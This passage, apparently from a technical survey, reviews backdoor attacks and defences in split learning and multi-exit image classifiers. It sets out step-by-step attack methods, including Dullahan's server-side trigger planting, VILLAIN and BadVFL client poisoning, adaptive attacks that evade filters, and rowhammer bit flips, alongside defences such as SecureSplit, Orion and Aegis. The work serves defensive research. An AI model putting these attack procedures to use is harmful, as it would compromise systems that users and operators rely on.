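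Tajalli and colleagues concluded that split learning is highly resistant to attacks from the server, but later work suggests that this conclusion was too general. According to Pu and colleagues, Yu and colleagues (2023) achieved a high ASR from the server by steering the training through modified gradients. *IBAS* describes a server that trains a "parrot" model to imitate the client's layers, then replaces some of the incoming intermediate outputs with poisoned ones to influence the gradients. *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (2025) describes SFI, another gradient attack from the server, which needs no access to the client's raw data. A server may not need to reproduce the exact update that a triggered image would cause, as long as the client's layers end up passing on a usable signal.

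### A server that waits until training is over

Dullahan, the attack designed by Pu and colleagues, leaves the client's layers alone. The server follows the protocol honestly during training and records what the client sends. Afterwards it alters its own layers:

1. It trains a copy of the client's layers on its own images. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the copy's outputs from the real client's, and the copy learns to fool it.
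2. It runs images with and without the trigger through the copy and finds the 50 numbers in the output that change most. Their average values on triggered images become the signature of the trigger.
3. It sorts the outputs of its own layers into as many clusters as there are labels. A few images of the target class, passed through the copy, show which cluster belongs to the target label.
4. It retrains its layers so that any input with the signature produces an output near the centre of that cluster, while other inputs produce the same outputs as before.

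With a white 4 × 4 square as the trigger, ASR ranged from 75.4% to 100% across three networks and three datasets, and clean accuracy fell by at most 1.2 points. The attack worked even with a poor copy of the client's layers. On CIFAR-10, replacing the real layers with the copy lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 81.3% to 55.5%, yet ASR was still 75.4%.

Since the server never tampers with gradients, a client can't detect the attack by checking them. Pu and colleagues recommend inspecting the server's layers after training. The only defence they tested was adding random noise to the training images, which left ASR between 68.5% and 86.5% on CIFAR-10 and reduced clean accuracy.

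### A client that poisons what it sends

A malicious client in a vertical system has no labels and can't change the ones on the server. But it can attach the trigger to examples that already have the target label. The server then learns from correctly labelled data to associate the trigger with that label.

The client first has to find those examples. In *VILLAIN* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the client infers which examples belong to the target class and adds a faint pattern to the intermediate outputs it sends for them. The attack in *BadVFL* (Dou and colleagues, 2023) alters the client's data instead. It estimates the labels using an auxiliary dataset and inserts the trigger into examples of another class, at the features that most influence the prediction. The intermediate outputs for these altered examples then move closer to those of the target class.

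With one malicious client out of four, Dou and colleagues measured an ASR of 76% for VILLAIN and 47% for BadVFL on CIFAR-10. Shui, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ProtoGuard-SL*, got 92% and 89% on the same dataset, also with one malicious client in four. The higher figures aren't surprising, since they poisoned 5% of the data rather than 1%, for 60 rounds of training rather than 40.

The vertical arrangement suits a few sensors that observe the same object, or companies with records on the same customers. It does not fit a fleet of cameras that each take their own pictures well. If those cameras also label their own training images, a malicious one can add a trigger to its images and change their labels, as in an ordinary backdoor attack. Tajalli and colleagues consider this feasible, but expect that training by honest clients would partly cancel the effect.

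### Labels, cut layer and the attacker's own data

The table compares the attacks on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Attacker's side | Access to the clients' labels | Attacker's own data | ASR on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate client | Server | Yes | 6,250–25,000 labelled images | Low in most settings; up to 78.7% with StripNet |
| Dullahan | Server | No | 5,000 labelled images | 75.4–81.4% |
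| VILLAIN | Client | No; infers them | A limited labelled set | 76% (Dou and colleagues), 92% (Shui and colleagues) |
| BadVFL | Client | No; infers them | A limited labelled set | 47% (Dou and colleagues), 89% (Shui and colleagues) |

The server in Tajalli and colleagues' experiments did worse than Pu and colleagues' server, even though it had all the labels and more data of its own. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) treats attacks from the server as much harder when it has no labels, but missing labels can't have been the main problem here. The difference probably comes from how each server used its data. Pu and colleagues trained a copy to match the real client's outputs, so the server learned the trigger roughly as the client would transmit it. Tajalli and colleagues' surrogate client started from different weights, and its objective didn't require its outputs to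 match those of the honest clients. The server may therefore have learned a version of the trigger that honest clients never send.

This would also explain why the cut layer mattered in one study and much less in the other. Each client layer can weaken or distort a trigger it was not trained on, but a server with a good copy of those layers can compensate. Pu and colleagues tried client parts of 4, 7 and 10 layers for ResNet-50 and 3, 4 and 5 for VGG-16, and ASR changed little. However, these are small parts of the networks, and a client that kept most of the layers might be much harder to copy from 5,000 images.

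Dullahan still needs some labels, because the server has to know which of its own images show the target class. Those images also came from the same dataset as the client's. A real server might only have similar images from another source, and Pu and colleagues didn't test how much that would weaken the attack. The two studies also used different networks and triggers, so comparing them can't isolate a single cause.

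### SecureSplit: removing outputs far from the majority

Bai and colleagues report that VILLAIN resists the defences they tried, including ones that adapt to it. SecureSplit, the defence designed by Dou and colleagues, is newer and does much better against it. In each training round, the server combines the clients' intermediate outputs for every example into one list of numbers and filters these lists:

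1. Compress each list to two numbers with UMAP, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points together.
2. Expand the result to the original length with a polynomial transformation, which exaggerates small differences.
3. Take the median of each number across all examples. These medians form a central point.
4. Find the smallest radius R around that point that contains at least half of the examples.
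5. Enlarge the radius and train only on the examples inside it.

The enlarged radius is

R' = (1 + 1/(α + σ)) R

where σ is the variance of the transformed lists and α is 1.5. With a σ of 0.5 the radius grows by half, and with a σ of 8.5 by only a tenth. Poisoned outputs tend to raise the variance, so the filter becomes stricter when an attack is likely. It always keeps at least half of the examples.

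In tests with one malicious client out of four and 1% of the data poisoned, ASR was between 2% and 9% for five attacks on four datasets. On CIFAR-10, it stayed below 10% even with 10% of the data poisoned. The transformation is essential, since ASR was between 57% and 70% when Dou and colleagues applied the same kind of filter to the original outputs.

SecureSplit assumes that most of the training data are benign. If more than half were poisoned, the medians could reflect the poisoned examples and the filter might remove the clean ones. Dou and colleagues argue that such a large attack would be easy to notice. Their argument is reasonable for a consortium of banks, but less so for a fleet of cheap devices that run the same compromised software.

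Dou and colleagues also tested an adaptive attacker who knows the central point and the radius, and who uses binary search to find the strongest trigger that still falls inside the radius. ASR was 5% to 8% when one of four clients was malicious, and 14% when three of eight were. The test is useful, but it varies only the trigger's strength. A more capable attacker might also change the trigger's shape so that triggered outputs resemble clean ones even after the transformation.

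The filter can also work without labels, and Dou and colleagues adapted it to the setup where clients keep their labels and train one after another. With two malicious clients out of ten, ASR was 4% to 8% with the filter, compared with 72% to 94% without a defence.

### ProtoGuard-SL: comparing outputs with class prototypes

ProtoGuard-SL, the defence by Shui and colleagues, uses the server's labels to check each class separately, whereas SecureSplit uses one central point for all classes. The server takes the median of each class's intermediate outputs as that class's prototype. It then describes every example by its cosine similarity to each prototype, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. An example's deviation score is the distance between its similarities and the median similarities of its class.

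Suppose there are three classes and the median similarities for dogs are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1. A clean dog sample with similarities of 0.85, 0.35 and 0.1 gets a score of 0.07. A poisoned one with similarities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.5 gets 0.45, because it is unusually similar to the third class.

The server ranks the scores within each class and computes

p = (number of examples with an equal or higher score + 1) / (number of examples in the class + 1)

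It keeps an example if p is above a limit α, which is 0.5 by default. In a class of 99 examples, the default keeps the 50 with the lowest scores. It therefore discards about half the training data, even when nobody is attacking.

The results on CIFAR-10 look similar for the new defence and VFLIP, an earlier defence that repairs unusual outputs. Each cell shows the attack success rate (ASR) with no defence, with VFLIP and with the new defence.

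| Attack | SecureSplit experiments | ProtoGuard-SL experiments |
|---|---|---|
| VILLAIN | 76% / 17% / 6% | 92% / 35% / 6% |
| BadVFL | 47% / 13% / 4% | 89% / 28% / 3% |
| Replacing outputs with a fixed trigger | 72% / 9% / 7% | 95% / 33% / 5% |
| Adaptive attack on SecureSplit | 79% / 15% / 8% | Not tested |

ProtoGuard-SL reduced ASR to between 3% and 8% on all three datasets. Shui and colleagues cite SecureSplit but don't compare ProtoGuard-SL with it, and they report no adaptive attack on their defence. An attacker could try to lower the deviation score by matching the target class's usual similarities.

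The defence also depends heavily on α. With α at 0.3, the server removes the most unusual 30% of each class, but ASR was still 46% to 69%. That is odd if only 5% of the data are poisoned and the poisoned examples stand out clearly. Many of them may have only moderately high scores. Alternatively, the 5% may refer to the whole training set, with the attacker poisoning only the target class. Each CIFAR-10 class is a tenth of the data, so half of the target class would carry the trigger and removing 30% could not be enough. A slightly higher poisoning rate might then defeat the default setting too.

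The accuracy figures also call for some caution. Both groups report 83% to 87% on CIFAR-10 with their defences, although they describe fully connected networks, which usually do much worse on this dataset. ProtoGuard-SL raised accuracy by 3 to 8 points even though it discarded half of the data.

### What a server can inspect when devices have exits

A few designs combine split training with early exits. In *Hetero-SplitEE* (Oda, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025), each device trains its own layers and one exit with a loss computed locally. The device also sends the cut layer's output for every training image to the server, which trains the deeper layers and never sends a gradient back.

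*COMSPLIT* (2024) instead trains the device's layers and exit together with the server's layers, using the sum of two losses. In *HARMONY* (2026), clients share a multi-exit backbone and vary the depth at which they hand over to the server. As of October 2026, no published study appears to have tested a backdoor attack or defence in any such system, so what follows is inferred from how the parts work.

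In Oda and colleagues' design, SecureSplit could filter the data that train the server's layers, because every training image reaches the server in some form. It would not protect the exit on the device, which learns from local data and receives no gradients, so any backdoor in that exit would remain even if the server removed every poisoned output.

The server's view is narrower still once the system is in use, because inputs that a device exit answers never reach it. Let e be the share of triggered inputs that a device exit answers, and d the share of the remaining ones that a check on the server detects. The server then detects

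(1 − e) × d

of all triggered inputs. With an e of 0.9 and a d of 0.95, that is 9.5%. An exit-activated backdoor makes early exits confident, so e could well be this high. An efficiency backdoor does the opposite and sends triggered inputs to the server, where a check could see nearly all of them. The operator could raise the exit threshold to give the server more to inspect, at the cost of more traffic and slower answers.

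Early exits would also limit a malicious server. Dullahan had an attack success rate of 81.4% for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. If exits on the device correctly answered 60% of triggered inputs, only the other 40% would reach the server, and the attack could succeed on at most about 33% of all triggered inputs. In Oda and colleagues' design, attacks that rely on gradients couldn't reach the device's layers.

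Filtering is also harder when devices use different cut layers. In one of Oda and colleagues' experiments, 12 devices used three cut layers, with four devices at each. The size of the intermediate output depends on the cut layer, so the server would probably need a separate filter for each group. If every device supplied the same amount of data, an attacker would need three devices for a majority in one group, rather than seven for a majority of the whole fleet. Oda and colleagues also note that different devices may produce dissimilar outputs for the same image, because nothing in the training aligns them. A filter that looks for unusual outputs might then reject honest devices.

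Checks on the device would cover the exits that the server can't see, but a dishonest device could skip the checks. *ZORRO* (2025) addresses this problem for split learning in general. Each client checks its own layers and supplies a zero-knowledge proof that it ran the check correctly, without revealing the layers to the server.

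## Defence experiments: comparing what different layers and exits predict

A backdoored network often gives a triggered image different labels at different depths. In Kaya and colleagues' test, the early exits mostly predicted the true class, while the final layer predicted the target label. Dong and colleagues' exit-activated backdoor does the reverse. A defender could in principle detect both kinds of backdoor by comparing the predictions of several layers.

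Five defences use intermediate layers or exits. Their designers report good results against ordinary backdoors or bit flips in memory. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have tested any of them against an exit-activated backdoor.

### Orion: scoring the disagreement between layers

In *Orion*, Huang, Wang and colleagues attach small side classifiers to several layers of a trained network that may contain a backdoor. The side classifiers have almost the same structure as SDN exits. The defender freezes the backbone and trains them on a small set of clean images, usually 1% of the training set. Unlike in an SDN, every image goes through the whole network, and the defender compares the side classifiers' outputs with the final one.

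Let F_1 to F_{n−1} be the label probabilities from the side classifiers and F_n those from the final layer. The score has three parts, each summed over i from 1 to n − 1:

Φc = Σ ‖F_i − F_n‖₁

Φs = Σ (1 − cos(F_i, F_{i+1}))

Φd = Σ max(F_i) · [label at i ≠ final label]

Φc adds up the absolute differences between each side output and the final one. Φs measures how much the output changes from one classifier to the next, using cosine similarity. The bracket in Φd is 1 if the two labels differ and 0 if they match, so Φd adds up the confidence of every side classifier that contradicts the final layer. The total is

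Φ = Φc + 2Φs + 6Φd

Φc alone would flag too many difficult clean images, because shallow classifiers often get those wrong. But shallow classifiers tend to have low confidence when they misclassify a clean image. On a triggered image, they can have quite high confidence in the original class, which Φd detects. The defender sets the cut-off so that 95% of the clean reference images pass.

Huang and colleagues tested six attacks with VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, and three of them with ResNet-56 on Tiny ImageNet. Each test used 500 clean and 500 triggered images. The table gives F1 scores, calculated as 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. Each cell shows the best score among three earlier detectors, followed by Orion's.

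| Attack | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| White square | 94.1% / 98.6% | 93.0% / 94.3% | 93.2% / 94.4% |
| Semi-transparent patch | 94.9% / 98.2% | 87.6% / 90.8% | 82.9% / 83.4% |
| Slight warping of the whole image | 92.2% / 98.7% | 92.4% / 97.6% | 78.7% / 81.4% |
| Different trigger for every image | 92.5% / 98.9% | 91.7% / 93.4% | Not tested |
| Trigger that works on one class only | 93.4% / 98.4% | 84.8% / 89.4% | Not tested |
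| Feature-hidden | 10.2% / 96.1% | 38.2% / 90.3% | Not tested |

Orion's advantage is small except in the last row, where a feature-hidden attack makes the deep layers' outputs for triggered images look like those for clean ones. The three earlier detectors check for unusual outputs in the deep layers, so they miss nearly all of these images. Orion can still detect that the shallow layers' predictions differ from the deep layers'.

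The F1 figures depend on testing with equal numbers of clean and triggered images, a mix that won't occur in real use. Suppose 100 of 100,000 images carry the trigger. A cut-off that rejects 5% of clean images would give about 5,000 false alarms, so even if Orion caught all 100 triggered images, only 2% of flagged images would carry the trigger. In the tests, a precision of 99.5% for the white square on CIFAR-10 implies that Orion flagged about 0.5% of clean images, while the figures for the feature-hidden attack imply 6.6%. Even the 0.5% rate would give about 500 false alarms in this example.

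The defence needs little data, but its F1 against the white square on CIFAR-10 fell from 94.3% with 0.5% of the training set to 48.1% with 0.1% (50 images). Four to six side classifiers worked best. The check added 1.7 ms per image for VGG-16 on a desktop graphics card. Huang and colleagues report no timings for edge devices.

They also try to recover a flagged image's true class by choosing the most common label among the side classifiers' labels that differ from the final label. On CIFAR-10, this gave the right class for an average of 80% of images under the first three attacks in the table, but only 20% when the trigger worked on one class.

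### What the score would do with an exit-activated backdoor

Huang and colleagues assume that backdoors take effect in the deep layers, as they saw in all six attacks on CIFAR-10. An exit-activated backdoor doesn't fit this assumption. A hypothetical example shows how the formula would behave in that case.

Take a network with three labels and three side classifiers. The target label is the first and the true class is the second. For a triggered image, all three side classifiers output (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) and the final layer outputs (0.05, 0.9, 0.05). Each side output differs from the final one by 0.85 + 0.85 + 0 = 1.7, and the only change between neighbours comes at the last step, where the cosine similarity is 0.11. This gives

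Φc = 3 × 1.7 = 5.1

Φs = 1 − 0.11 = 0.89

Φd = 3 × 0.9 = 2.7

Φ = 5.1 + 2 × 0.89 + 6 × 2.7 ≈ 23.1

A clean image of the first class might have side outputs (0.7, 0.15, 0.15), (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), the last of which equals the final output. Φc is then 0.4 + 0.2 + 0 = 0.6, Φs is about 0.01 and Φd is 0, so Φ ≈ 0.6. Any sensible cut-off would separate the two images.

So Orion could well detect the triggered image, even though its designers had the opposite kind of backdoor in mind. An ordinary backdoor that fooled the final layer and left the side classifiers correct would also score 23.1 with these numbers, because the score doesn't depend on which of the two is wrong.

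That symmetry makes label recovery fail. The vote excludes any label that matches the final layer's, so in this example it can only return the first label, which is the attacker's, even though the final layer's label is correct. An operator who suspects both kinds of backdoor would do better to reject the image or show it to a person.

The score is also slow to compute because it needs the final output, so every input has to run through the whole network. In the earlier invented system, with 5 ms on the device and 50 ms for upload and server, the average time would rise from 25 ms back to 55 ms. Stopping at the third side classifier and treating it as the final layer wouldn't help, because the triggered image's three outputs are identical and it would score 0, lower than the clean image's 0.6. For the same reason, requiring two exits to agree before an input may leave would probably not stop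 this backdoor.

### An attack on Orion that conflicts with the exit-activated attack

Huang and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the defence. This attacker alternates between training side classifiers on clean data and training the backbone so that both the final layer and the side classifiers give triggered images the target label. After 100 rounds, the ASR was 99.2%. Orion's F1 was 6.7% with the attacker's side classifiers but 97.2% with side classifiers the defender had trained on other clean images.

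This is hard to reconcile with Dong and colleagues' results. Both attackers altered a backbone to fool stand-in classifiers, and in Dong and colleagues' experiments the effect carried over to exits that the victim trained later. Here, the defender's classifiers still disagreed with the final layer on nearly all triggered images, so the effect evidently carried over poorly.

The number of surrogate exits could explain the difference. Dong and colleagues covered every layer in the first 80% of the backbone, while Orion works best with four to six side classifiers. An attacker who uses that few has less reason to change the layers in a way that fools every classifier. Dong and colleagues also froze their surrogate exits while altering the backbone, instead of retraining them in alternation. Neither study isolates these factors, so it is unclear how reliably a publisher can control exits that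 other people train.

### EarlyExodus: an early exit that falls for the trigger

*EarlyExodus* (Douch, Abid and colleagues, 2025) deliberately makes the exits disagree. The defender trains the network, but an attacker has poisoned some of the training data. The defender adds early exits and trains them with an objective that makes the exits predict different labels on poisoned inputs. The early exit learns to predict the attacker's target label, while the final exit still predicts the true class. The early exit thus acts as a decoy whose predictions reveal the target label.

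Douch and colleagues tested LeNet-5, ResNet-32 and GhostNet on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. They report that the attack success rate averaged about 3% across seven attacks and that clean accuracy fell by less than two points.

The 3% presumably refers to the final exit, and it would not hold if the early exit were allowed to answer. Suppose the early exit gives the target label to 95% of triggered inputs and the final exit gives it to 3%. If the early exit answers 60% of triggered inputs, then

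ASR = 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.03 = 0.58

This protection requires running every input through to the final exit, so the early exit can serve as an alarm but can't save computation.

The finished network also produces the same pattern of labels as one with an exit-activated backdoor. If its owner removed the exits and published the backbone, a buyer who added new exits might get an exit-activated backdoor that the owner never intended. This would depend on whether the response to the trigger comes from the shallow layers or mainly from the early exit's own weights.

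*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) describes a similar decoy, a shortcut branch that learns the poisoned samples early in training. On CIFAR-100, it reduced the ASR of a BadNets attack from 100% to 0%, with a clean accuracy of 75.5%. The paper also reports an attack with triggers optimised to keep the branch from learning them, but the branch still learned them and the ASR was 0.01%. As with Orion, an attack optimised against one copy of the defence worked badly against another.

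### Aegis: random exits against bit flips

Aegis defends against an attacker who tampers with a clean network after deployment. In rowhammer, a program reads certain rows of memory so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip. If those bits belong to a network's weights, a few well-chosen flips can plant a backdoor. Many of these attacks change only the final layer, so early exits offer some protection. But an attacker who knows about the exits can target the busiest ones. With VGG-16 on CIFAR-100, three exits of an ordinary SDN handled more than 75% of the inputs.

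Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Aegis*, therefore make the choice of exit unpredictable:

1. Freeze the backbone and train an exit at every hidden layer.
2. For each input, pick three to five exits at random, with the final layer among the candidates.
3. Stop at the first of these that reaches the exit threshold, which is between 0.8 and 0.95. If none does, use the deepest one picked.

They also flip the most influential bits in a copy of the backbone and train the exits on that copy's outputs as well as on normal ones, so that the exits learn to cope with damage.

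The table shows ASR ranges over eight combinations of network and dataset, with at most 50 flipped bits. An adapted attack is one that takes all the exits into account.

| Attack | No exits | Ordinary SDN | Aegis |
|---|---|---|---|
| TBT: backdoor in the final layer | 64.1–100% | 9.0–65.8% | 10.1–36.0% |
| ProFlip: backdoor in any layer | 77.4–99.1% | 19.9–75.0% | 15.6–33.9% |
| TA-LBF: one chosen image, no trigger | 51.8–100% | 0.3–71.1% | 0.3–20.1% |
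| TBT, adapted | Does not apply | 35.0–96.3% | 27.0–58.1% |
| ProFlip, adapted | Does not apply | 57.8–92.4% | 25.8–43.6% |
| TA-LBF, adapted | Does not apply | 78.2–100% | 10.2–60.8% |

For ProFlip, the reduction in ASR reached a factor of 5 in only one of the eight cases, so Wang and colleagues overstate it when they summarise the results as a 5- to 10-fold reduction. The random choice adds protection against the adapted attacks, which succeed against an ordinary SDN about as often as the basic attacks do against a network without exits, but much less often against Aegis.

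The experiments are also closer to real edge hardware than most. On a Jetson Nano and a Raspberry Pi 4, the average run with Aegis took 46% to 59% of the original network's time, so Aegis keeps much of the benefit of early exits. Wang and colleagues carried out a rowhammer attack on a PC, where flipping 10 bits gave an ASR of 77.8% on the unprotected network and 2.0% with Aegis.

None of this applies to a backbone that was malicious from the start, and Wang and colleagues treat backdoors in finished models as a separate threat. Adding exits to a frozen backbone is the step that activates an exit-activated backdoor. Choosing the exit positions at random would help little, because the attacker has altered most of the layers. In Dong and colleagues' VGG-16, 11 of 14 layers had surrogate exits. If an operator picks three of the 14 at random, the chance that all three fall outside the altered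 range is 1 in 364. In the worst case, where all 11 exits confidently give the target label, more than 99% of triggered inputs would receive it. The real figure would be lower, since the earliest exits often miss the trigger. Training on flipped bits wouldn't fix this either, because the training images don't carry the trigger.

But Aegis might well help against an ordinary backdoor in the deep layers, as the plain SDN did in Kaya and colleagues' test.

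### TED-LaST: following an image's neighbours

Mo, Cheng and colleagues (2025) do not use exits in *TED-LaST*. At every layer, they check how close a new image is to clean images of the class that the network finally predicts. At layer l, they sort a set of clean reference images by the distance between their outputs and the new image's output. K_l is the position of the first reference image that belongs to the predicted class.

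A clean stop sign usually has another stop sign as its nearest neighbour, so K_l is 1 or close to it. If an ordinary backdoor makes the network classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign, the image still sits among stop signs in the shallow layers, where the nearest speed-limit sign might rank 40th among its neighbours. By the last layer, the nearest speed-limit sign ranks first. K_l therefore starts high and falls in later layers, which is unusual for a real speed-limit sign.

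The detector multiplies each K_l by a weight between 0 and 1, which is higher where the classes are clearly separated. It then compares the weighted sequence with those of clean images from the same predicted class. The cut-off allows about 5% false alarms.

Attackers can obscure this pattern by including some triggered images with their correct labels in the training data, or by training with only parts of the trigger. Against two published attacks that combine both techniques, the method's F1 was between 92.9% and 98.0% on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. An earlier version scored between 60.1% and 95.4%, and STRIP scored at most 12%. Mo and colleagues then built more elaborate attacks, in which the label depends on the image's original class and the strength of the trigger. The method's lowest F1 against those was 85.6%.

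An exit-activated backdoor should also be visible in the K values if the image goes through the whole network. The final layer predicts "stop", but the shallow layers place the image among speed-limit signs, so K is high there. The layer weights could hide this, because the layer with the worst class separation always gets a weight of 0, and a K of 40 in a shallow layer with a weight of 0.1 counts as only 4. However, exits can only work on layers that separate the classes reasonably well, so those layers would have higher weights.

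If a backdoored image leaves the network at an early exit, most of the disagreement between predictions that the defence relies on disappears. The exit predicts the target label, and the image's nearest neighbours at the layers up to that exit also belong to the target class.

### BeniFul: rebuilding the output of a middle layer

In *BeniFul*, Li, Zhang and Ma (2024) train a variational autoencoder on a single layer's outputs for clean images. The autoencoder compresses each output to a few numbers and rebuilds it. Because it is trained only on clean images, it tends to lose the part of the signal that comes from a trigger. For each new image, they pass both the real output and the rebuilt one through the remaining layers. They flag the image if the two labels differ and the rebuilding error is above a limit.

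Averaged over five attacks on ResNet-34, BeniFul's AUC was 0.962 on CIFAR-10 and 0.953 on Tiny ImageNet, compared with 0.834 and 0.829 for STRIP. STRIP needs 100 runs of the network per image in this comparison, while BeniFul needs one run plus the autoencoder and a second pass through the last few layers. BeniFul needs far more clean data than Orion because its autoencoder trains on 15% of the training set.

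The choice of layer matters for an exit-activated backdoor. Li and colleagues read the output after 13 of ResNet-34's 16 residual blocks, about 81% of the way through. Dong and colleagues' surrogate exits stop at 80%, so a released model may already have recovered much of the true class by the layer that Li and colleagues read. A defender could read a shallower layer, but the published tests don't cover that.

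BeniFul can also remove a backdoor. The defender retrains the network on clean images to keep the labels correct while moving the middle layer's outputs away from their original values. Average ASR fell from 99.2% to 4.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 99.1% to 2.4% on Tiny ImageNet, while accuracy dropped by two to three points. This looks more promising against an exit-activated backdoor than plain fine-tuning. But Li and colleagues measured ASR only at the final layer, where an exit-activated backdoor has an ASR near zero before any repair. A useful test would have to add exits after the retraining and measure ASR at those exits.

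### How the five defences compare

| Defence | Attacker assumed | Data the defender uses | Layers that each input runs through | Tested on a converted model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orion | Publisher who controls all training | 1% of the training set, clean | All | Partly: exits added to backdoored networks, but no input left early |
| EarlyExodus | Somebody who poisons the training data | The poisoned training set | All, for a safe answer | No: the defender trains the network and exits |
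| Aegis | Somebody who flips bits in memory | The original training set, clean | Up to the exit that answers | Yes, but with a clean backbone |
| TED-LaST | Somebody who poisons the training data | 200 clean images per class | All | No |
| BeniFul | Somebody who controls data and training | 15% of the training set, clean | All, and the last few twice | No |

Only Aegis lets inputs exit early, and it protects against a different attacker. The other four defences need the deep layers for every input, so on a split system the device would have to send everything to the server. They suit an operator who can run the full computation for every input, or who applies them to only some inputs.

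### Checks a buyer could run after conversion

The simplest defence is to scan every exit of the converted model, though no published test shows how well this works. The attack on Orion gives some reason to scan with freshly trained classifiers, because manipulated layers that fool one set of classifiers may not fool another. If the existing exits and the new classifiers respond very differently to a candidate trigger, that would also be a warning sign.

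A buyer could also test each exit separately, using only the images that trained the exits, to measure how accurate each one is and how often it confidently disagrees with the final layer. This takes little effort and would reveal a badly trained exit, but probably not a backdoor. Stamping common patterns on the images, such as squares and checkerboards in the corners, would have exposed the trigger that Dong and colleagues used, but an attacker can easily choose a pattern the buyer doesn't test.

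A third option is a random audit during use. The device answers as usual but also runs a small share r of the early-exiting inputs through the rest of the network, and the operator compares the two labels. This comparison should be very informative against an exit-activated backdoor, because the final layers of Dong and colleagues' released models almost never gave triggered images the target label. For nearly every audited triggered image that left early with the target label, the two labels would therefore differ.

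The chance of auditing at least one of n triggered inputs that left early is

1 − (1 − r)^n

With r at 5%, the chance of auditing at least one triggered input is 40% for 10 such inputs and 95% for 60. In the invented system with an average of 25 ms, where 60% of inputs exit on the device, the audits would add an average of 0.05 × 0.6 × 50 = 1.5 ms of computation and transfer per input. The audit can run after the device has answered, so users need not notice it. During an outage, the device could store the selected images and send them later.

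Clean images also cause disagreements, which limits what an audit can find. Suppose 10,000 clean inputs exit early each day, the operator audits 500 of them, and 2% of those show a disagreement. That makes 10 disagreements a day, or about one for each of ten labels. An attacker who uses the trigger 20 times that day adds roughly one more, which nobody would notice. If the attacker uses it 400 times, the audit picks up about 20 more, all with the same label at the exit, and a count per label would reveal them. An audit can therefore uncover heavy use of a backdoor but not an isolated attack on one stop sign, and the device has already acted on the wrong answers by the time the audit finds anything.

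An attacker could defeat the audit by making the final layer output the target label too. The released model would then contain an ordinary backdoor, the kind that scanners such as Neural Cleanse look for before conversion. Using both checks would make it harder for a publisher to hide a backdoor than using either alone. As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to have tested a random audit against a backdoor in a multi-exit network, with or without a scan beforehand.
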